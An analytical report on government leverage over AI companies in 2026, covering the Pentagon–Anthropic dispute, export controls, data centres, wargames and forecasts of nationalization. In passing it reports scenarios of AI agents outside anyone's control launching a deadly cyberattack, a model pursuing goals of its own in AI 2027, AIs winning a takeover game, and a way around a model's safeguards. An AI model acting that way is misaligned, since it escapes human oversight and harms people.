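The Pentagon originally accepted a contract with Anthropic that barred two uses of Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within 180 days, as Rozenshtein recounts. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until Friday to agree. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). That label keeps a supplier out of government systems.

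Amodei (2026) refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The first use Anthropic barred was mass surveillance of Americans. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. The second was fully autonomous weapons, for which he thought current models were too unreliable. He said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, neither limit had hindered the armed forces so far. He also pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

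The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either way, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). It objected to a supplier setting limits beyond those in the law. A reasonable argument for this position is that a commander who relies on a model in wartime needs to know that its maker will not withhold it over a disputed use.

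On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, barred military contractors from doing any business with it, and allowed six months for the handover, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported. Anthropic received formal notice the following week.

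The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but did not do so. The threat alone did not change Anthropic's position, though Rozenshtein had thought it might be enough. Several rivals had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, so officials may have thought it easier to change suppliers than to fight over a contested law. An order under the act would also have left the military dependent on the engineers of a company it had just called a risk.

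### A deal in one night, a replacement in seven months

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes contract language that allows use for "all lawful purposes" but bars the company's models from directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own filters on them and involves staff with security clearances. Three days later it announced an added clause against tracking Americans with purchased data, a practice that was one of Amodei's main worries.

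It is unclear how much freedom the Pentagon gained by replacing Anthropic with OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* calls the two companies' conditions functionally identical. One difference is that OpenAI's contract mostly refers to existing laws and policies, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that did not depend on them. OpenAI took the work even though it opposed the supply-chain label on Anthropic, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

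Delivering the models took much longer than reaching the agreement. OpenAI's models were not yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses (Engadget, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*). *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) summarizes reports that the military was meanwhile using Claude in the war with Iran. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another model (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

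On 10 September, 195 days after the ban, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps the military plan strikes, had switched months earlier. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had finished replacing Claude, with no effect on operations. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with freely downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

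Much of this delay came from the work of switching models, not from the company's refusal. Engineers had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any new model had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. An expert quoted in Scientific American said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months. Every model also makes its own kinds of mistakes, so staff who had learned when to distrust Claude had to learn this again for its replacement. A Chinese ministry that changed models would have to do most of the same work.

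Sankar and Michael both had reasons to describe the change as painless, since Palantir sells Maven and Michael had helped lead the dispute. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. But another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government systems' lack of features such as tools for building agents and access to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

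Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude for as long as necessary on the terms it had proposed in the talks, which kept both limits, and the government used Claude while preparing a replacement. The refusal itself therefore cut off no one's access, and the seven months were the time needed to change suppliers. The refusal would have been more serious if the military had urgently needed one of the two barred uses, because no other model was ready on its classified systems. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake. If a second model had already been approved and installed, the Pentagon could probably have switched in days.

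### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws to label it a risk. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon can stop buying Claude, but it cannot tell contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

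On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered part of the contract. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and contractors' defence work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

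On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

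The two rulings came 181 and 210 days after Hegseth's announcement. By the second ruling, the Pentagon had moved nearly all its classified work away from Anthropic, so the lawsuits protected the company's other business but did not slow its replacement. The lawsuits are poor evidence of how long a court might delay a DPA order, since the government never issued one.

The episode could lead some companies to obey sooner, because they saw what happened to Anthropic, and lead others to avoid building their products into military systems, where a later dispute could drive away civilian customers. The first effect seems stronger so far, or at least the second has not stopped OpenAI, Google and xAI from taking classified work. Even before the ban, Anthropic was the only one of its peers still outside a new military network, according to *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s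 Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

### Two models withdrawn in a day

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order on the security risks of advanced AI. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would let the government examine their strongest models before release, and it stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits without a law authorizing them.

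On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which had a legal basis, and Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in response. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. American rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic probably withdrew the models for Americans too because an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality. It restored them on 1 July, 19 days later.

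Observers disagreed about the government's motive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears, while Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were continuing their feud with Anthropic. But the government soon made a similar request of OpenAI, with which it was on better terms. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. It added that this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

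American companies obeyed these demands about as fast as Chinese ones had obeyed theirs:

| Order to stop | Time to comply | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| China: Ant's share listing, November 2020 | None | Years |
| China: orders for an Nvidia chip, September 2025 | Days | More than a year |
| US: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Same day | 19 days |
| US: the Pentagon's own use of Claude, February 2026 | About seven months | Still in force |

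Courts did not slow the June withdrawal, because Anthropic complied before any judge could have ruled. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off in minutes, and few companies would risk penalties for illegal exports by waiting for a ruling. In the table, the government's own department was the slowest to comply, as it had to replace what it gave up.

Both governments also struggled to decide in time. American officials acted after Anthropic had released its models, and Chinese regulators ordered the sale of Manus to Meta reversed only after Meta had paid. The American order ended much sooner, perhaps because it was meant to fix a particular problem, whereas Beijing wanted a lasting switch to Huawei chips.

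Government review then became routine without any new law. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the American approach as case-by-case intervention that left companies very uncertain. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but kept it secret. China's chatbot rules are far more intrusive, but developers can read them in advance. By October, Commerce officials had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and an analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

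RANE warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors abroad. A 19-day pause is unlikely to have much of either effect by itself. The larger risk is that foreign customers may prefer a weaker Chinese model they can download and keep to an American one that the US government can suddenly cut off.

### Attempts to coordinate the industry

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the wartime atomic bomb project. He directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where AI models would help plan and run experiments. The department aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

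In December, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, signed memoranda of understanding to take part. Such memoranda do not normally oblige signatories to deliver anything. The department published a list of 26 scientific challenges in February 2026 and offered research teams $293 million in March. These first steps were preparations for discoveries. The mission's first demonstration was due after 270 days, on 21 August. Even if it met that deadline, it would be too slow for most crises, though reasonably fast for a race.

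Another of the president's decisions conflicted with the mission. Ten weeks after Anthropic signed its agreement, he told every agency, including the Energy Department, to stop using the company's products.

The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies was also voluntary. The administration wants companies to police themselves through outside audits and reports to their boards. Scott Kupor, a senior official, argues that this can be as powerful as government oversight, because companies that mislead their boards or investors could face action under securities law (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). Better reporting might help officials recognize a threat sooner, but it doesn't give them the power to redirect a company's engineers or chips.

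On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", having met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Kupor is one of its chairs, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the president's new AI czar, is supposed to coordinate it. The group has 120 days to finish its work, which gives it until around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Kupor has suggested that it may recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

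Curi describes two camps in the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles have encouraged some oversight, including the reviews of new models. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, and Emil Michael worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition.

Yet Michael has also threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He seems to object to general rules more than to pressure on particular companies. The June withdrawal gives companies reason to take the threat seriously.

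These divisions make the president's personal attention important. Tsebelis's theory counts the president as one veto player, but officials who disagree can delay a proposal before it reaches him, and a company can take its case to whichever side is friendlier. In August, members of Congress criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). A party-state can have similar divisions, as China's competing provinces show.

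### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

The administration moved much faster in November, after Nvidia's board removed Jensen Huang as chief executive following reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. Over the weekend of 21 November, Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to speak to Huang and work with the board. Vance helped assure the directors that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat. On Monday, Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him and said it had received input from senior levels of the government.

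The Washington Post then reported that Hegseth and his deputy had considered using the Defense Production Act to pressure Nvidia's board. The law does not let a president choose a company's managers, but an official told the newspaper that it could force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military work. A Pentagon official denied that the department's leaders had proposed this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* summarizes both accounts.

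A liberal-market government was therefore able to influence the leadership of the most important AI chipmaker in a few days, without a formal order. How much the pressure mattered is uncertain, because the board said its own talks with Huang had satisfied it. Changing a chief executive also takes only a vote, so the speed is weak evidence of how quickly Nvidia could make more chips for the government.

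### Data centres and mobilization by profit

Companies that expected to make money committed the most American resources to AI. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, up from roughly $400 billion in 2025, and some later raised their plans. Most of the money was for data centres and their equipment, though the total includes projects abroad and other spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

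The four companies' planned investment equals about 2 per cent of American GDP. It is also close to what Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate China's entire industrial policy costs each year, although their figure counts tax breaks and cheap land rather than investment. The companies planned to invest $293 million, the amount the Genesis Mission offered to researchers, every four hours.

The companies can quickly decide to build, but construction takes longer. Work on OpenAI's first large Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, began in June 2024, and OpenAI was using part of it by September 2025, about 15 months later. xAI's Memphis site, which took four months, is an exception.

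Getting electricity can take even longer. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically asked to join the grid about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Makers of large gas turbines have sold several years' production in advance. Some developers therefore generate power on site. xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis before it had permits for them, which led to complaints about pollution and a threat of legal action. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025.

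Local opposition also delays data center construction. Data Center Watch, a research group, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. The president ordered faster federal permits in July 2025, but state and local authorities make many of the decisions. China has an advantage in power supply. It added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind, compared with roughly 50 in the United States. But its AI companies are short of good chips, and a government would find a shortage of either power or chips hard to fix in a crisis.

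In an emergency, the US Energy Department can quickly order a power plant to keep running, as it did with several ageing plants in 2025. It could also ask data centres to reduce their commercial work, which would free electricity and chips within hours.

If the government needed more computing time for existing models, the companies' interests would probably match its own. Suppose a cloud company has used private investment to buy a million chips, all rented to customers, and the government needs 50,000 of them for three months to find flaws in the electricity grid's software. The company would be paid, and its other customers would lose 5 per cent of their capacity. The Defense Production Act protects a firm from liability when a priority order makes it break another contract.

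Companies' commercial interests match the government's needs less well when no commercial customer wants the work. A secure data centre for secret military models may stand half empty in peacetime, so companies will not build enough of them unless the government pays. A commercial boom also gives companies less reason to volunteer for government work. American carmakers had plenty of customers in 1941 and were slow to take on war work, and AI developers are in a similar position today.

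An order to stop could bring the companies into direct conflict with the government. If the equipment in a data centre costs $30 billion and lasts five years, it loses about $16 million in value every day, even if it sits unused. A company that had borrowed to buy the equipment could accept a pause of a few days, but after several months it would have strong reasons to demand compensation or go to court. Anthropic went 19 days without its best models, but that does not show how it would respond to an order without an end date.

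Private investment also depends on investors' confidence, which a crisis could destroy. A war over Taiwan, for example, would cut off most supplies of advanced chips and probably cause share prices to fall, so companies might cancel new data centres when the government wanted more. The government would then have to pay for construction itself, as it did through the Defense Plant Corporation in the 1940s. Matching the current rate of private investment would cost more than $50 billion a month.

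## Simulation games and forecasts of government takeover

By early December 2026, neither the Chinese nor the American government had taken over a leading AI company. Researchers have used games and forecasts to explore what might happen if either tried.

In a typical game, players take the roles of national leaders, officials or company executives. A facilitator describes a situation, and the players decide how to use the money and powers that come with their roles. The facilitator then works out what happens next, often rolling dice for uncertain actions. The organizers record the players' decisions and reasons. The reasons are usually better evidence than the results, because the results depend on rules the organizers wrote.

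### Nationalization in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game in 2019. Some players run governments, including the Chinese and US governments, and others run developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu. In 2024 the game's three lead facilitators reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent party drew out their findings through structured questioning, so the findings are largely three people's judgements of what tended to happen.

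Players on the American side found it harder than those on the Chinese side to nationalize companies fully, and they did so less often. Governments also formed partnerships with companies, but these often left the companies in charge of deploying their models. Players rarely invoked the Defense Production Act.

The American findings fit later events fairly well. The Pentagon never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and OpenAI still runs the models it supplies to the military. The main exception was Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

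The Chinese finding fits less well, because Beijing has not nationalized any leading developer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) suggests that China has little need to seize a company because it can already steer companies through chip supplies, state purchases, registration rules and party channels. A seizure could also drive away the engineers who make the company valuable. Players may have assumed that China would want to nationalize a developer because it has the power to do so.

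The rules alone could also produce such a result. Suppose a facilitator decides that an American attempt at nationalization succeeds on a roll of 17 or more on a 20-sided die, and a Chinese attempt on a roll of 5 or more. If each side tried once per game, 43 games would produce about 9 American nationalizations and 34 Chinese ones. The difference would reflect only what the facilitator already believed about each government's chances.

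### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has run a series of exercises about crises caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at every intellectual task. Girven, who works on the series, reports 52 two-hour sessions covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to an average of 13 or 14 players per session.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six sessions of one scenario. Players first read intelligence reports that China plans to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players debated whether to believe either claim, and often recommended more investment and looser energy rules. They also wanted a framework for working with AI companies. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain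 a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action that bypassed normal government procedures.

The American company in this scenario wants the government's help, so the players did not have to overcome a refusal. The Chinese programme amounts to less than a third of what the four largest American investors planned to spend in 2026.

A companion report with the same main title, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), covers four game sessions about a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable robots, vehicles and other connected machines, but doubted the government could do it. They expected to need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the machines.

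The players first struggled to find out who was responsible. They wanted to deter China from acting in the Taiwan Strait if it had launched the attack, but wanted its help containing the agents if they were acting alone. They thought the government could hardly do both, so a slow investigation would delay the decision.

Seventeen of the 50 players in these four sessions were current or former government officials. In one session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Everyone played a senior American official, so no one represented a company that could stall or sue. The sessions are useful for studying how officials recognize a threat and decide what to do, but they can't show how long firms would take to comply or deliver.

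RAND also ran three sessions in Europe, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government's own policy had failed. Close ties between a state and a company can therefore make it harder for the state to order the company to stop. Beijing could face the same problem with DeepSeek if the state-backed AI fund becomes a large shareholder.

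### How likely is a government-led project?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on a forecasting workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The organizers asked how likely it was that the US government would lead the development of the first AI system to make research on AI algorithms ten times faster, assuming that this happens in the United States by the end of 2035. To count as leading the project, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and to acquire the finished model.

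The average answer was 34 per cent, made up of five possibilities:

| Form of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led group of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalized partway through | 4% |
| Company compelled by law | 3% |

Participants gave compulsion a low probability partly because companies already want to build such a system. Some thought staff would resign if their company were nationalized, or leave for a rival if a law forced it to work for the government. But five of the 11 said compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

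Past innovations might support a higher figure than 34 per cent. The organizers sorted 35 American ones into five overlapping groups. The government had led 78 per cent of the very expensive projects but only 23 per cent of the important AI models. Weighting all five groups equally gave a 59 per cent chance of a government-led project. Deciding which group is the best guide takes judgement. On average, the participants thought a perfectly informed forecaster's answer could lie anywhere from 11 to 61 per cent.

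The forecasters saw the historical data and one another's reasons, but mostly kept to their first estimates. Differences in those first estimates accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the final ones. The same caution applies to simulation games, since players can argue for hours without changing their beliefs.

Organizers' assumptions can matter even more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a game in which players represent governments, AI companies and the AIs themselves. One version assumes that the American government is competent and very worried about AI, and another assumes the same of China's. A player of both reported that the humans won easily in the first, by pausing AI development, and that the AIs won easily in the second. The player thought China had much less leverage. Neither game tested whether either government would be that competent.

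### The takeover in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which the US and Chinese governments take more control of AI. In mid-2026 China is about six months behind the United States and has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. China's leader begins to nationalize AI research. Companies first have to share information, and over the following year the best researchers join a group led by a fictional company, DeepCent. More than 80 per cent of China's new AI chips go to one secure site at a nuclear power station.

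A fictional company called OpenBrain has a clear lead over its American rivals. After Chinese spies steal its best model in February 2027, the president considers nationalizing the company but only adds security requirements to its defence contract. In October a leak reveals that a newer model may be pursuing goals of its own, and officials join a committee that oversees the company. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but gives up after employees protest. In one of the two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the rivals' computing power to OpenBrain.

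| Forecast | Date in the scenario | Events by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China starts to merge its AI research | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it |
| Most new Chinese chips go to one site | From mid-2026 | No public sign of it |
| One American company is clearly ahead | 2026 | Several compete closely |
| Washington tightens security at the leader | February 2027 | Not due yet, but officials already review new models |
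| Officials join a committee overseeing the leader | October 2027 | Not due yet |

The Chinese half of the forecast looks wrong so far. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are still separate, competing companies. The Huawei chips that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install in Inner Mongolia equal only about a tenth of Huawei's projected output for 2026. A secret programme may exist, but it would be hard to hide a site that received most of the country's new chips.

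The US government acted earlier than in the scenario, and for different reasons. Officials restricted Fable 5 after learning of a possible way around its safeguards, without waiting for China to centralize or for spies to steal a model. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud business had alerted them. A company can evidently help a government recognize a problem with another company's model sooner by reporting it.

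The American forecast also assumed a single leader. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project noted that several companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026, and wrote a new scenario with two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. A government with several good suppliers has less reason to seize one. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, for example, officials turned to its competitors.

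*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 article, has been more accurate so far. It called comparisons with the Manhattan Project unrealistic and predicted that the US government would increase its control of AI step by step. That is close to what happened in 2026, although a war or a Chinese breakthrough could still lead to a sudden takeover.

### Would a seized laboratory keep working?

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), by a former employee of a leading laboratory, argues that AI depends so much on a few researchers that seizing a lab would be less useful to a government than seizing a steel mill, which would come with most of what it needed to make steel. Many of the choices behind a successful model rest on experience that nobody has written down. Researchers can explain some of it if they want to, but the government can't seize it along with the computers.

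The essay illustrates its argument with an invented dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The government first gets access to an existing model, which is out of date within months. It then demands the latest one, but that model refuses some military tasks because of how the company trained it. When the government forces the company to retrain it, staff stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave within a month. Investors then lose confidence, and the government has to support the company with loans. In return, it demands board seats, reports and security clearances, which slow the work further, and it ends up controlling a company that is no longer a leader.

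The mechanism is plausible, but the scenario assumes that each problem leads to the next. Someone who worked in a laboratory may also overestimate how hard its staff are to replace. The best real evidence that staff have this power is probably OpenAI's crisis in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. But Microsoft had offered them jobs, and a coming share sale gave many of them a financial reason to want Altman back. A government could make it harder for a rival to hire a laboratory's entire staff.

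Pay would keep some researchers at work, especially those who would lose shares if they left early. To avoid official salary limits, a government could leave the company in private hands. But many of the most important researchers already have tens of millions of dollars, and a seizure might reduce the value of their shares.

Contracts are a weaker tool in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that stop people from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law can stop researchers from taking files with them, but not from using their general skills elsewhere.

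Patriotism could matter more in a war. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the American atomic bomb project on grounds of conscience, after learning in late 1944 that Germany was not close to a bomb. The others stayed, but most had joined willingly and had no rival laboratory to go to. American AI companies also employ many foreigners, who may feel less loyalty to the United States. Security rules could exclude them from secret work. The government could threaten their visas to keep them in their jobs, but some might leave the country instead.

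Automation may be the strongest reply. The essay accepts that a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is much harder to control than one where 15 executives supervise automated research. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, so staff are probably losing some of their bargaining power. A government that waited might take control with fewer damaging resignations.

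The Chinese government could make it harder for researchers to leave the country. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Chinese law also lets employers who pay compensation stop some staff from joining a competitor for up to two years. But Chinese officials would have as much trouble as American ones telling whether a resentful researcher was holding back a good idea.

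The damage from a seizure would depend heavily on how long the government needed the laboratory. Suppose a takeover halves the rate of progress of a laboratory that is six months ahead of its foreign rival. The rival would catch up after a year, so the government could lose a race by seizing the laboratory. In a two-month crisis, the laboratory would lose only one month of its lead, and the government could use the laboratory's existing models throughout.
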